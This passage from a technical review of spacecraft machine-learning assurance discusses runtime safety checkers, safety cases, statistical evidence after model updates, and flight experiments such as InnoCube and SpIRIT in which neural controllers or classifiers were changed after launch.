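0.2 + 2n × distance

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. The number n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second, so the distance counts for 0.002054 m/s per metre. The limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres, 0.22 m/s at 10 metres and 0.2 m/s at contact.

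To apply the formula, let h be the limit minus the actual speed. A spacecraft 100 metres away that is closing at 0.35 m/s has an h of about 0.055 m/s. With α(h) equal to 0.1h, h may fall by at most 0.0055 m/s each second. The limit drops by 0.0007 m/s each second as the distance shrinks, so the spacecraft may speed up by no more than about 0.0048 m/s each second. If the model outputs an acceleration of 0.02 m/s each second, the checker cuts the thrust to roughly a quarter. If the spacecraft is already at the limit, the checker makes it brake by at least 0.0008 m/s each second. These figures leave out the accelerations from orbital motion, which are large enough at this distance that a real checker has to include them.

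The value 2n has a physical basis. Dunlap and colleagues' equations show that a spacecraft coasting around the target in the plane of the orbit has a speed of 2n times its distance from the target at its closest point. A lower slope would forbid the larger parking orbits. Dunlap and colleagues use 4n, however, which allows 0.61 m/s at 100 metres and leaves room for tilted loops. Both limits are reasonable, and a checker can enforce either one perfectly, so somebody on the project has to choose one and be ready to explain why.

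A speed limit also requires thrusters strong enough to keep the spacecraft within it. Dunlap and colleagues offer a proof of this for a 12-kilogram spacecraft with up to 1 newton of thrust along each axis, within 10 kilometres of its target. The printed condition leaves out the mass, comparing the thrust in newtons directly with a required acceleration of about 0.29 m/s². One newton accelerates 12 kilograms at only 0.083 m/s². The conclusion may well still be right, because a separate cap of 10 m/s along each axis rules out the extreme case that produces the 0.29 figure. A careful reviewer would nevertheless ask for a corrected proof before signing.

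A checker of this kind guarantees only a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. It does not guarantee a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens, so a spacecraft that stops 50 metres short and never docks still obeys the speed limit. To prove that the spacecraft always arrives, Mandal and colleagues had to analyse the neural network itself. They made the problem much smaller by reducing each of the network's two inner layers from 256 units to 20 and starting the approach from 5 metres away instead of 150. Several other methods they tried on the same exercise failed. They also summarise work that produced a controller with provably safe behaviour, but a proof of either property that depends on the network's parameters applies only to that network.

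### The safety cage

The ECSS machine learning handbook describes an architecture for runtime assurance called a safety cage. Engineers first list the ways the model could fail and identify catastrophic states. They then define a warning region from which the spacecraft can still recover. If the spacecraft enters that region, the cage either prevents a change of state (inhibition) or forces one (action).

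The handbook's example is a lunar lander that uses a model to estimate its height and time its engine firing. Firing late could destroy the lander, while firing early mostly wastes fuel. A conventional algorithm makes a coarser estimate in parallel. The cage compares the two estimates and checks whether the incoming data resemble the model's training and test data. If the estimates disagree, a written rule determines which one the lander should use.

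The docking checker can calculate from the laws of motion what a given thrust will do. The lander's cage has no comparable law for checking whether the model has read its sensor correctly, so it must compare the model's reading with another one, which may also be wrong. Engineers can therefore prove more about a limit on movement than about a check on perception.

ECSS advises against using one learned model to guard against the errors of another. For category B software, it suggests running the model and the cage that checks its results on hardware that shares as little as possible, so that one power failure does not stop both. It also advises logging the moments just before the cage rejects a result. Engineers should also check the switch to the backup, since the spacecraft may pass through other unsafe states during the switch.

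ECSS expects that better verification will eventually let some models work without a safety cage. The PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-Board Software* (2023), a study for ESA, gives reasons to think this will take time. For the most critical systems, the consortium would require formal verification (mathematical proof about the software) as well as testing and a safety cage. But it tried the available tools for verifying individual models and found that they suited only particular kinds of network, were awkward to use and could not handle problems of industrial size. A project following this advice in 2023 would therefore have needed proofs that the tools could not yet produce. The consortium also had not applied its method to a real mission.

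### A checker for a whole satellite

In *Glass Box at Orbit*, Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026) propose a checker for CubeSats (small, standardised satellites). It tests every action against six conditions before any command reaches the hardware. An action must leave at least 0.5 watts of spare power, must not raise the chance of a collision above 1 in 10,000, and must not run with the battery below 20 per cent. The other three conditions concern temperature, radiation and the model's confidence in its own output.

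Seven more rules apply to sequences of events. For example, the satellite must report any anomaly to the ground within two orbits and stay in safe mode until recovery is confirmed. The checker approves an action that meets all six conditions. It blocks an action that fails a serious condition. If the failure is less serious, it flags the action and substitutes a safe default.

In the worked example, a satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow when its model proposes to search an image for wildfires. The solar panels supply 4.20 watts and the satellite already uses 3.70. The search would need another 0.52, leaving a shortfall of 0.02 watts, so the checker flags the request. Barma and colleagues then postpone the search by six minutes, to a time when they say the satellite will be back in sunlight. But a satellite at the example's altitude of 550 kilometres normally spends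 about half an hour in shadow, so the search would begin in the dark, on battery power. The power check would presumably flag the request again, but the example shows that a sensible-looking response to a flag can easily be wrong.

The design's confidence check is another weakness. To estimate the model's confidence, the satellite runs the model 20 times with small random changes, so the check depends on the software it is supposed to test. These repeated runs also undermine Barma and colleagues' theorem that checking time does not depend on the size of the model, since 20 runs of a larger model take longer. All the results come from analysis and simulation. *Glass Box at Orbit* is useful mainly as a list of what a satellite's checker might cover.

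### Testing the controller in stages

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) combines ground tests with in-flight monitoring. Most of its authors work at The Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. Kerianne Hobbs also co-wrote both docking papers, one with Dunlap and colleagues and the other with Mandal and colleagues, so the three papers do not come from independent research groups.

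Their example is a neural network that chooses where a CubeSat should point. It has to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. At every stage, the network's commands affect the satellite's simulated motion, which affects the network's next input. Replaying recorded data would show whether the software runs, but not the effects of its decisions.

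The team ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, ten with the network on the same type of processor used in flight, and eight that also included a twin of the satellite's attitude-control board. The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and exposed an error in how those commands were calculated. The thousands of simulation tests had not led the team to correct either problem, which is a good reason to run some tests on flight-type hardware too.

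Hobbs and colleagues also built a watchdog, a statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the satellite will keep meeting its requirements. When they tried it on data from a later flight, the predicted performance began to fall about 900 seconds into the run. The satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, when it turned away to protect the sensor from the Sun. Nearly six minutes' warning would be useful to an operator in contact with a satellite in low Earth orbit. At Mars it would be slightly too short for a reply from Earth, even when the planets are closest. One run also cannot show how often the watchdog gives false warnings or misses a failure.

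Hobbs and colleagues describe several designs for runtime assurance, which they call guardrails, but leave evaluating their performance to future work. They point out that the available designs depend on which commands the checker can reach. For example, if the network outputs pointing directions and another company's software turns these into motor commands, a checker on the network's output cannot directly enforce a torque limit.

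### The York safety case for a fire detector

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (2023), Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues from the University of York and the company Craft Prospect present what they believe is the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component. They designed a system of eight CubeSats that would look for wildfires over Oregon and send short alerts to the ground. A wrong alert could hurt people, even though the satellites would not steer themselves.

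The safety case starts with two hazards: emergency services miss a fire, or they go to one that does not exist. The team used these to derive requirements for the system and then for the model. The model must find 95 per cent of fires, place each one within six pixels (180 metres) of its true position, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month. It must do so across listed types of land, levels of cloud, fire sizes, seasons and times of day. Separate arguments connect these requirements to the training data, the choice of model and the test results, so a reviewer can ask at each step why the team believed a claim.

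On 1,000 image tiles from the same collection as the training data, the model missed eight fires and raised no false alarms. Another organisation then chose harder test images without telling the developers which ones contained fires. The model failed on every urban image, mostly by reporting fires that were not there, although it was intended for use over urban land. It also misplaced a fire in one other image, and the team could not explain why. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should rule out use over cities. Without the outside test, the team might have approved the model for urban areas because it had raised no false alarms in the first test.

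The last tests ran the model on satellite-type hardware with real images of Oregon. The team had planned to check its alerts against NASA's fire records, but those came from observations at different times, so people judged the images by eye instead. The result depended heavily on how strict they were:

| How strictly people judged doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generously | 0 | 0 |
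| Moderately | 4 | 27 |
| Critically | 7 | 96 |

The model made 921 detections in these tests, so it met the 95 per cent requirement on any reading. Hawkins and colleagues say that it "marginally missed" the false-alarm limit on the strictest reading, but the count of 96 on that reading is nearly double the limit of 52. The limit is also monthly, whereas the count comes from simulated passes that they do not convert into a period of operation. Even the moderate count could break the limit if the satellites produced it twice in a month. The team published enough for an outsider to see these problems, which is the main strength of a safety case as a means of accountability.

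When Hawkins and colleagues published, the model had not flown on the satellites, and they left the effect of updates on the safety case to future work. Much of the safety case would still apply after an update, including the hazards and the reasons for each requirement, but the claims about the model's performance would need new evidence.

### What remains valid after an update

Suppose a team tests a model in 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. The team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Engineers approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of failure-free trials.

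Under this bound, a satellite that makes 100 decisions a day could still fail every ten days on average. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the team would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues' project included eight tests with control hardware. Even if all eight went perfectly, they would exclude only failure rates above roughly 31 per cent. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 images from one pass over one forest would not qualify.

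The 3,000 successes do not count towards a retrained model, because they were achieved with the old parameters. The PASSIONS Consortium warns that retraining can substantially change a system's behaviour. The team can test the new model on the same 3,000 cases, provided nobody used them to train or select it. If engineers keep retraining until a version passes, they are using the cases to select the model, and the results no longer support the 0.1 per cent figure.

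If a team compresses a classifier without meaning to change its answers, some evidence about the original can carry over to the new version. The new version can fail where the old one succeeded only if the two disagree, so its failure rate can exceed the old one by no more than the rate of disagreement. That rate is probably below 0.1 per cent if the two versions agree on 3,000 fresh, representative inputs. This check takes as many trials as before, but nobody has to label the inputs, which saves a lot of work when the images come from Mars. It is little use after retraining to correct drift, because that retraining is meant to change some answers.

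A proof about the checker does not have to be redone when the network changes, because the docking limit holds for any u_model, including one from a network trained after engineers wrote the proof. The limit also holds if the network adapts on board, so the proof is the strongest ground evidence available for a model that keeps learning. Hobbs and colleagues expect onboard training to rely heavily on guardrails and watchdogs, but their framework does not cover how to verify it.

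The proof holds only while the vehicle, sensors and limits stay the same. If a thruster weakens, the spacecraft may be unable to brake as the proof assumes. A new model may also require changes to the checker. In *Glass Box at Orbit*, the power check uses the model's power consumption of 0.52 watts, so a larger model needs a new figure, and the confidence threshold needs new tests. Hobbs and colleagues' watchdog was trained on the internal activity of one network, so engineers would have to retrain it after updating the network, and onboard adaptation could make it unreliable without anyone noticing.

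The checker can also fail because of a bug in its own code. Formal proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computing environment. A flight checker is well suited to the same method because it is written code and usually far smaller than the network it guards. A mission could prove that the checker never crashes and keep that proof each time the model changes. The proof would not show that 0.2 m/s is a safe speed for contact, or that the code will keep working if radiation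 alters the computer's memory.

### Simulation error, bad sensor data and unlisted hazards

Ground tests rely on a simulation of the spacecraft, and proofs rely on simplified equations of its motion. Dunlap and colleagues assume that the target follows a circular orbit and that the spacecraft loses little mass as it manoeuvres. When Hobbs and colleagues reran their simulations with the flight's actual starting conditions, the simulated orientation was mostly within 5 degrees of the satellite's orientation in flight. The largest differences occurred as the satellite settled after big turns. A team can allow for such errors by setting a stricter limit than the proof requires, but it has to know roughly how large the errors are.

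Bad sensor data can make a checker approve an unsafe command even when the checker works as designed. Suppose the docking spacecraft is 20 metres from its target but its range sensor reads 100 metres. The checker allows 0.41 m/s when the true limit is 0.24 m/s. If the model uses the same sensor, it may well propose the higher speed, and neither the model nor the checker will detect a problem. ECSS suggests redundant sensors or a different kind of source, such as a camera alongside a laser rangefinder. The team then needs a rule for deciding which reading to use when they disagree.

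A checker also enforces only the limits that people thought to write down. The docking rule restricts speed but not the direction of approach, so a spacecraft could obey it and still drift into the target's solar panel at 0.2 m/s. The York team's list of two hazards omits an attacker who sends false alerts. The people who approved such a list would have to answer for an omission, whichever version of the model was running.

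## Flight experiments with models changed after launch

Several small satellites have run machine-learning models that were uploaded or changed after launch. Their results help check the simulations used to produce evidence on the ground, because real satellites have wheels that stick, unreliable sensors and only a few minutes of radio contact at a time. Most of these satellites received model updates from the ground, but a few trained part of a model on board.

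### How long an upload takes

The time needed to upload a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A 10-megabyte model contains 80 million bits, so uploading it takes 1,250 seconds (about 21 minutes) at 64 kilobits a second, or 40,000 seconds (about 11 hours) at 2 kilobits a second. Both figures assume that nothing is resent and that the link carries nothing else during the upload.

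If each pass over a ground station gives ten minutes of contact, sending the model takes three passes over the faster link and 67 over the slower one. At four good passes a day, the slower link would take nearly 17 days. If the old model is making mistakes, it either keeps making them during that time or stays switched off.

Some satellites can receive even less data. SpIRIT, an Australian satellite about the size of a large shoebox, could receive roughly 100 kilobytes a day because several instruments shared its link, according to Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* (2026). Its cloud detector has about 2.5 million parameters. At the usual four bytes each, these take up about 10 megabytes, so uploading a complete replacement would have taken about 100 days.

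One way to make a model small enough to upload is to store each parameter less precisely. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (Izzo, Meoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to train an image classifier for OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite that served as a laboratory for new software. To fit the model through the satellite's uplink, competitors had to use 16-bit numbers, which take up half the space of 32-bit ones. They had only ten labelled image patches for each of eight kinds of scene to train on. In ground tests the winning model recognised 89 per cent of the ice patches but only half of the river patches. A team can therefore succeed in uploading a model that it should not trust with every kind of image.

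### A pipeline for repeated updates

ION SCV003, one of the ION satellites operated by the Italian company D-Orbit, has demonstrated the basic cycle of updating a model from the ground. The satellite took images and sent them down for labelling, and engineers then retrained the model on Earth (Du, 2025).

The Canadian company Mission Control wants to make such updates routine. Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations*, a paper for the SpaceOps conference, set out the company's procedure for a satellite called Persistence:

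1. Engineers clean the new images and label them, either by hand or with another model's suggestions.
2. People review the labels and approve the ones that may be used.
3. Engineers train new versions and convert the best one into the format that the satellite's software needs.
4. They test that version on a copy of the flight hardware.
5. They place it in a registry, with a description of how to run it, where the flight team can find it.
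6. The team uploads files called patches, which contain only the parts of the model that have changed, and schedules a time for the satellite to apply them.

Patches save the most data when engineers keep most of the parameters fixed during retraining. If every parameter changes, a patch may be almost as big as the model. The team must also know which version is on board, because applying a patch to the wrong version would produce an untested model.

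A model has to reach 70 per cent accuracy to enter the registry. The version that the team trained before launch scored 86.9 per cent at sorting satellite images into 11 types of scene. Under the rule as Bonham-Carter and colleagues describe it, a replacement that scored 71 per cent would pass even if the model already in orbit were more accurate. The hardware test is also modest, since the model only has to run on a set of test images. A stricter test would check that the model gives the same answers on that hardware as it did on the engineers' computers.

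The procedure keeps each model's training logs, test results and saved intermediate versions, so an investigator could trace a bad decision back to the images behind it. People approve the labels, but the paper does not identify anyone who approves the upload. The developers hand the model over at the registry, and a project could easily require a signature there.

The team tested the value of retraining before launch by dividing its images into four blocks by season and adding them to the training data one at a time. Accuracy on the next block first fell and later rose. Bonham-Carter and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the model having trained on three-quarters of the data by then, and acknowledge that the blocks were not a true sequence in time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drift in flight.

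The flight itself should be a better test. The team plans to spend at least a year comparing models it keeps retraining with models it freezes soon after launch. Without the frozen models, nobody could tell whether retraining had improved accuracy or the later images were easier. Persistence went into orbit in June 2025, but the company's page on the mission, *Canada's Giant Leap for AI in Space*, still describes the demonstration as future work.

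### Experiments on OPS-SAT

Mission Control had earlier worked on OPS-SAT, a satellite that ESA operated from December 2019 until May 2024. It carried SmartCam, a neural network that sorted images so that unwanted ones could be discarded. In September and October 2023, with the satellite in orbit, Mission Control reprogrammed the chip that ran the network. The chip was a field programmable gate array, whose circuits engineers can rearrange by sending it a new configuration. The company then split SmartCam's calculations between this chip and the satellite's ordinary processor.

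The experiment was meant to run an existing network more efficiently, not to retrain it, but a network can give slightly different outputs when different circuits do the arithmetic. The model version alone would not show that the circuits had changed, so a decision record should also include the chip's configuration.

Airbus attempted a more ambitious experiment with HOPAS, a controller meant to learn continuously while it steered the satellite, which would have made it a case of onboard adaptation. A conventional controller calculates how hard to turn the satellite's reaction wheels, which make the satellite rotate the opposite way when they speed up. A neural network then adds a correction, and learns by trial and error which corrections improve the pointing. In simulations of ESA's Solar Orbiter, whose wheels had shown unexpected friction, HOPAS pointed the spacecraft almost ten times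 as accurately as a controller that engineers had retuned by hand.

On OPS-SAT, the difficulty was getting data to the controller. *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues, 2023) explains that HOPAS needed a reading of the satellite's orientation twice a second. In one three-hour test in orbit, the slowest reading took 13 seconds, about 13 per cent of requests failed, and the internal data link was down for the whole of the last hour. A controller that kept acting on an old reading could build up to a large, sudden command to the wheels. The team changed the software so that it would command no torque, or turning force, until a new reading arrived, and would not learn from the gap in readings.

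The ground copy of the satellite could not have exposed every problem, because it had only one of the three wheels the controller needed and returned impossible orientation readings. A later test in orbit, with wheel commands fixed in advance, revealed a sign error in part of the software, which the team corrected.

By the time of the 2023 paper, HOPAS had neither steered OPS-SAT using its own measurements nor learned anything in orbit. The team had lost a summer to a corrupted file system. In slides that ESA hosts, the team calls the flight an attempt and lists a full performance campaign as the next step.

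The team's choice of safeguards is open to criticism. Airbus had built a safety mechanism especially for HOPAS but relied on OPS-SAT's ordinary fault protection instead. Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues argue that operators could easily switch the experiment off, which is a reasonable justification for a short test on an experimental satellite. They also point out that the special mechanism had never triggered in simulation. This is a weak reason, because the team later found most of its unexpected problems in the connection to the real satellite, which it had not tested early enough.

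### A neural network steers InnoCube

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. That October it became the first satellite to turn to a commanded orientation under the control of a neural network, according to *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025).

The Würzburg team trained the network entirely on the ground, using reinforcement learning in a simulation. The network set a torque for each of three reaction wheels once a second. The team rewarded it for turning towards the target and settling there, and penalised it for moving away. They also varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent and added sensor noise, so that the network would not depend on one exact version of the satellite.

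The first flight test took place on 30 October 2025 during a pass over the ground station. The network brought the satellite within one degree of the target on every axis in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four and a half minutes.

This network had been trained without the limits that applied in flight. Shortly after the satellite entered orbit, operators had tightened the rules so that rotating faster than 20 degrees a second would shut the controller down. The team therefore trained the network for another billion simulated seconds, nearly 32 years, with penalties for spinning too fast. It then uploaded the new 105-kilobyte version. Even a 2-kilobit-per-second link could carry it in seven minutes, while the 10-megabyte model would take 11 hours.

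In December the new version completed one series of seven manoeuvres and another of six, taking 44 to 124 seconds to settle each time and then staying within one degree of the target on every axis. InnoCube's conventional controller met the same standard in three of seven manoeuvres and two of six. Djebko and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair, because engineers had designed the conventional controller for a mission that needed pointing only to within 17 degrees and had not tuned it after launch.

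The satellite measured its turns with gyroscopes alone and did not check them against the Sun or the stars, so the one-degree figure describes only how closely the network followed the gyroscopes' estimate. If a gyroscope drifted, the satellite could have ended up pointing elsewhere. The experiment also included only 13 manoeuvres, and seven of them were mostly repeats of the same turn. Even if all 13 had been independent, 13 successes would exclude only failure rates above about 21 per cent.

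The flight is stronger evidence that a network can cope with faults missing from its simulation. InnoCube's wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and measured wheel speeds could jump by 185 revolutions a minute when the actual speed had not changed. The team had not modelled either problem. When a wheel stuck, the satellite could not hold its target, but the network recovered once the wheel responded again.

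The team also had to decide whether the network could fly on a satellite that differed from the one it had trained for. InnoCube is unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's magnetic field twists it, and onboard electromagnets have to counteract this. The simulation assumed that two sets of electromagnets would be available, but operators cancelled the software change needed to run both, for safety reasons. On the worst axis, the satellite's magnetism measures 0.459 ampere square metres and one set provides about 0.35, which leaves about 24 per cent uncorrected. The network had trained with errors of up to 25 per cent, so the team flew it without retraining. The margin was small, since the electromagnets' measured strength ranged from 0.31 to 0.39. Djebko and colleagues published their reason and figures, so an outsider can check the decision.

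### What could have stopped the InnoCube network

InnoCube used a safety cage, the form of runtime assurance that ECSS recommends. One part capped the wheels' speed and acceleration whatever the network commanded. The other monitored the satellite separately from the control software. If a measurement crossed a set limit, this monitor would switch off the active controller and leave the satellite idle, and the wheels would power down after a while. The conventional controller would not take over automatically. An operator had to reset the system before another experiment could begin.

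An idle satellite may tumble, but InnoCube can safely wait for a person because it has solar panels on all four long sides and gains more power than it uses while tumbling. Waiting could cause the loss of a spacecraft that must keep one panel facing the Sun or is about to land.

Operators could watch the earliest tests live during passes of up to 12 minutes. Later tests ran unsupervised, and the team limited each to 15 minutes. The safety cage never had to stop the retrained network, so the flight did not show how well the cage would respond if the network really failed.

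The team also guarded against bad files by testing new networks on a ground copy of the satellite. The satellite never loaded an uploaded network automatically, so a restart would not reload a file that had crashed the software. It could store several networks and switch between them on command, which made rollback simple. Djebko and colleagues do not name the person who authorised each version to steer.

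The flight data were published, which is unusual and helps anyone who wants to question the conclusions. The data contain a reading every two seconds, but the network issued a command every second, so readers can judge the spacecraft's pointing but can't reconstruct every decision.

### The Air Force flight

In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had steered another small satellite. This network was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it went through simulations and laboratory tests before it was uploaded to the satellite, which was already in orbit. AFRL (2026) reports that the network controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention, and reached its objective while avoiding hazardous conditions.

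The announcement does not identify the satellite. It also does not give the number of manoeuvres or any measure of accuracy, so nobody can compare the result with InnoCube's. A single orbit, about an hour and a half, is long enough to show that a network can steer a satellite but too short to reveal drift or rare failures.

The laboratory flew two protective systems, a watchdog and guardrails similar in design to those of Hobbs and colleagues. Both ran in "shadow mode", so the team could see their responses, but the responses had no effect.

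Shadow mode is a sensible way to test a new safeguard, since a false alarm could otherwise interrupt a manoeuvre that was going well. But neither system could have stopped the network on this flight. AFRL does not explain what would have stopped it, or when the ground or a conventional controller could have taken over. The satellite may well have had ordinary fault protection too. On the published evidence, InnoCube is the better example of a network operating under enforced limits.

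### Early training on board

OPS-SAT also hosted one of the earliest experiments in training models on board a satellite. Labrèche, Evans and colleagues (2022) used data from the satellite to train small models that could help protect its camera lens from sunlight. The best of them reached 89 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two possible answers. *Learning in Orbit* (2026), a paper on training and attitude control aboard a spacecraft, credits OPS-SAT with the first retraining of an onboard model on live data from its own flight.

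In 2022 another D-Orbit satellite, ION SCV004, trained a cloud detector. Full images would have been too much for its computer to handle, so researchers from Oxford University and the company Trillium Technologies split the work between two models. A larger model, already trained, reduced each image to 128 numbers. A second, very small model then learned on board to recognise clouds from those numbers. ESA's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* describes this as a world first and suggests the technique would let models adapt to changing conditions in space.

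Joukhadar and colleagues point out that ION SCV004 learned from images that people had prepared on Earth, with a fixed split between training and test examples. The experiment showed that a satellite's computer could do the training, but it did not count as onboard adaptation because the system did not adapt to anything it met in flight. This makes accountability easier, because engineers could repeat the training on Earth with the same images and inspect the result.

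### How SpIRIT adapted its cloud detector

The SpIRIT team, mostly at the University of Melbourne, used images the satellite had taken. Joukhadar and colleagues believe theirs is the first public report of a model adapting in flight to new data without the training images being routinely sent to Earth or new parameters to the satellite. The qualifications matter because small models had already been trained on board OPS-SAT with that satellite's own data. SpIRIT's contribution was to train an image classifier this way, using correct answers supplied from the ground.

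SpIRIT's cloud detector was trained on 76,800 images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites with much better cameras. On 128 of SpIRIT's own images, it was right only 42 per cent of the time, while a program that always answered "cloudy" would have scored 74 per cent.

Sending the images to Earth was impractical. Each one took up 6 or 7 megabytes, and SpIRIT could send down about 1 megabyte a day, so all 128 would have taken more than two years. The team used this procedure instead:

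1. **Collect.** The satellite ran its original model on the 128 images, at most 20 at a time, and sent down the model's scores with the time and place of each image. This took seven runs over several weeks.
2. **Label.** On Earth, the team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around the centre of each image. If the average was above 20 per cent, the label was "cloudy". If the 36 values varied too much, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points or more, the satellite sent down a thumbnail and a person chose the label. People labelled 27 images in this way and the weather data settled the other 101.
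3. **Select.** The team compared the model's estimated probability of cloud, *p*, with the average cloud cover, *w*, written as a fraction. It chose the ten images with the largest conflict, |*p* − *w*|, and sent the satellite only their labels.
4. **Update.** The satellite went through the ten images five times and adjusted the last layer of the network. All the earlier layers stayed fixed.
5. **Audit.** The satellite ran the adapted model on other images and sent down the scores. The team compared these with the original model's scores on the same images.

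All ten training images showed clear sky, but the original model's scores, after the team corrected them on the ground, classified all ten as cloudy. The team had planned to audit the other 118 images but recovered results for only 20 before faults on the satellite ended the mission.

### What the SpIRIT audit found

The original model was right on two of those 20 images, and the adapted model was right on 19. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.100 to 0.971.

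The team achieved part of this gain without changing the network. Before the update, it converted the original model's scores into better probabilities on the ground and set a new cut-off between "clear" and "cloudy". This raised the number of right answers from two to eight and the F1 score to 0.538.

The sample may also make the adapted model look better than it is. Seventeen of the 20 images were cloudy, so a program that always answered "cloudy" would have been right 17 times, with an F1 score of 0.919. The adapted model was right 19 times, mistaking one of the three clear images for cloudy. Joukhadar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and unbalanced, and say that the model's behaviour on clear images is especially uncertain. Sixteen of the 20 audit labels came from weather data, so an error in that labelling method could affect both the training and the audit.

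The original model classified only three of the 20 audit images as cloudy, but after training on ten clear images it classified 18 as cloudy. This is puzzling, because training only on images labelled "clear" would normally make a model more likely to classify images as clear. The paper does not explain the result. It is possible, because a change in the last layer can affect different images in opposite ways, but a reviewer would want to rule out a simpler cause, such as software on the satellite reading the labels the wrong way round.

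Nobody can settle the question by repeating the training, because the full images stayed on a satellite that the team can no longer use. Leaving the images on board made the update practical, but it also meant losing the best evidence about it. The team kept the labels, scores, times and locations, which show how the model's answers changed but not why.

The team might have been able to update the model from the ground. In the standard version of this type of network, the last layer combines 1,024 numbers that the earlier layers calculate from each image. If SpIRIT's network was similar, the satellite could have sent down those numbers for all 128 images in about half a megabyte, or half a day's downlink capacity. The team could then have trained the last layer on Earth, tested it on the other 118 images and sent back about 4 kilobytes of new parameters. They would have seen the test results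 before the new model ran, and could have kept an exact copy of it.

The audit took place after the adapted model was activated. Joukhadar and colleagues mention approved labels and limits on each run, but they do not name anyone who authorised the adapted model to run or set a score it had to reach. They also do not describe a rollback procedure. The satellite could have restored the original model from the old last layer alone, which would have fit in a few kilobytes of memory.

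### The flights compared

The table lists the flights in which a model, or the means of running it, changed after launch. It also includes HOPAS, which did not reach that stage. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts discussed above.

| Flight | What changed | Who approved it | What was logged | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ION SCV003 | Image model, retrained on Earth | – | Images sent down for labelling | – |
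| Persistence (plan) | Image models, retrained on Earth and sent as patches | Reviewers approve labels; nobody named for the upload | Training logs, test results, versions, images and outputs | Failure of a test before upload |
| OPS-SAT, SmartCam | Chip configuration that ran the network | – | – | – |
| OPS-SAT, HOPAS | Test software only; no learning in orbit by the 2023 paper | Nobody named | Data delays, wheel commands, rotation | Ordinary fault protection; operators; a time limit |
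| InnoCube | Steering network, trained on Earth | Operators set limits; nobody named for activation | Orientation, rotation, wheel speeds and commands, every two seconds | Safety cage; operators; a 15-minute limit on unsupervised runs |
| Air Force satellite | Steering network, trained on Earth | Nobody named | How the watchdog and guardrails would have responded | Not described; both safeguards only observed |
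| OPS-SAT, lens protection | Small models, trained on board with flight data | – | – | – |
| ION SCV004 | Small cloud detector, trained on board with data prepared on Earth | Nobody named | Predictions on test images | Not described |
| SpIRIT | Last layer of a cloud detector, trained on board with flight images | People or a weather rule settled labels; nobody named for activation | Scores, times, places, labels and a comparison on 20 images | Limits on images and training passes; no rollback described |

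The approval column is the least complete. A forum that wanted to know who had accepted the risk could not find out from these publications, even for the two flights in which a network steered the satellite. The missing names do not prove that nobody signed off, because research teams write papers to report technical results. Operators on a small university satellite may also sit in the same room as the developers and agree on a change aloud.

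### Limited links and long delays

All these satellites flew in low Earth orbit, so the experiments covered slow links, short passes and unsupervised runs, but not long signal delays. During InnoCube's first test, operators in contact with the satellite could have intervened before the 114-second manoeuvre ended. At Mars, even when the planets are closest, a command could not have taken effect until about six minutes after the first sign of trouble.

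SpIRIT's procedure would work better over long distances, because it took weeks and nobody had to reply quickly. A 45-minute round trip for signals would add almost no time. Its labels would be harder to produce elsewhere, because they depended on detailed records of the Earth's weather, and most places a probe might visit have no close equivalent. A team working on Mars images would probably have to send down more thumbnails or find another independent way to check the model's answers.

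Distance would also change which safeguards are suitable. InnoCube could wait safely for an operator because it was in a stable orbit with enough power. A spacecraft descending to a surface needs a backup that can finish the manoeuvre by itself. None of these flights tested an automatic handover from a failing network to a conventional controller. The longest experience of software acting under interplanetary communication delays comes from the Mars rovers.

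## The operating record of autonomous rovers and satellites

A few rovers and satellites have used decision-making software for years, far longer than any experimental satellite has. Nearly all of that software is conventional rather than learned. The exceptions are some image classifiers on an Earth satellite and a language model that planned two rover drives from the ground. The long records are therefore better evidence of how people supervise autonomous software than of how reliable learned models are.

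### Earth Observing-1

NASA launched Earth Observing-1, a satellite for testing new cameras, in November 2000. After it met its original goals, a team led from JPL uploaded software called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) reports that the software ran as an experiment from 2003 and became the satellite's main operations system in November 2004.

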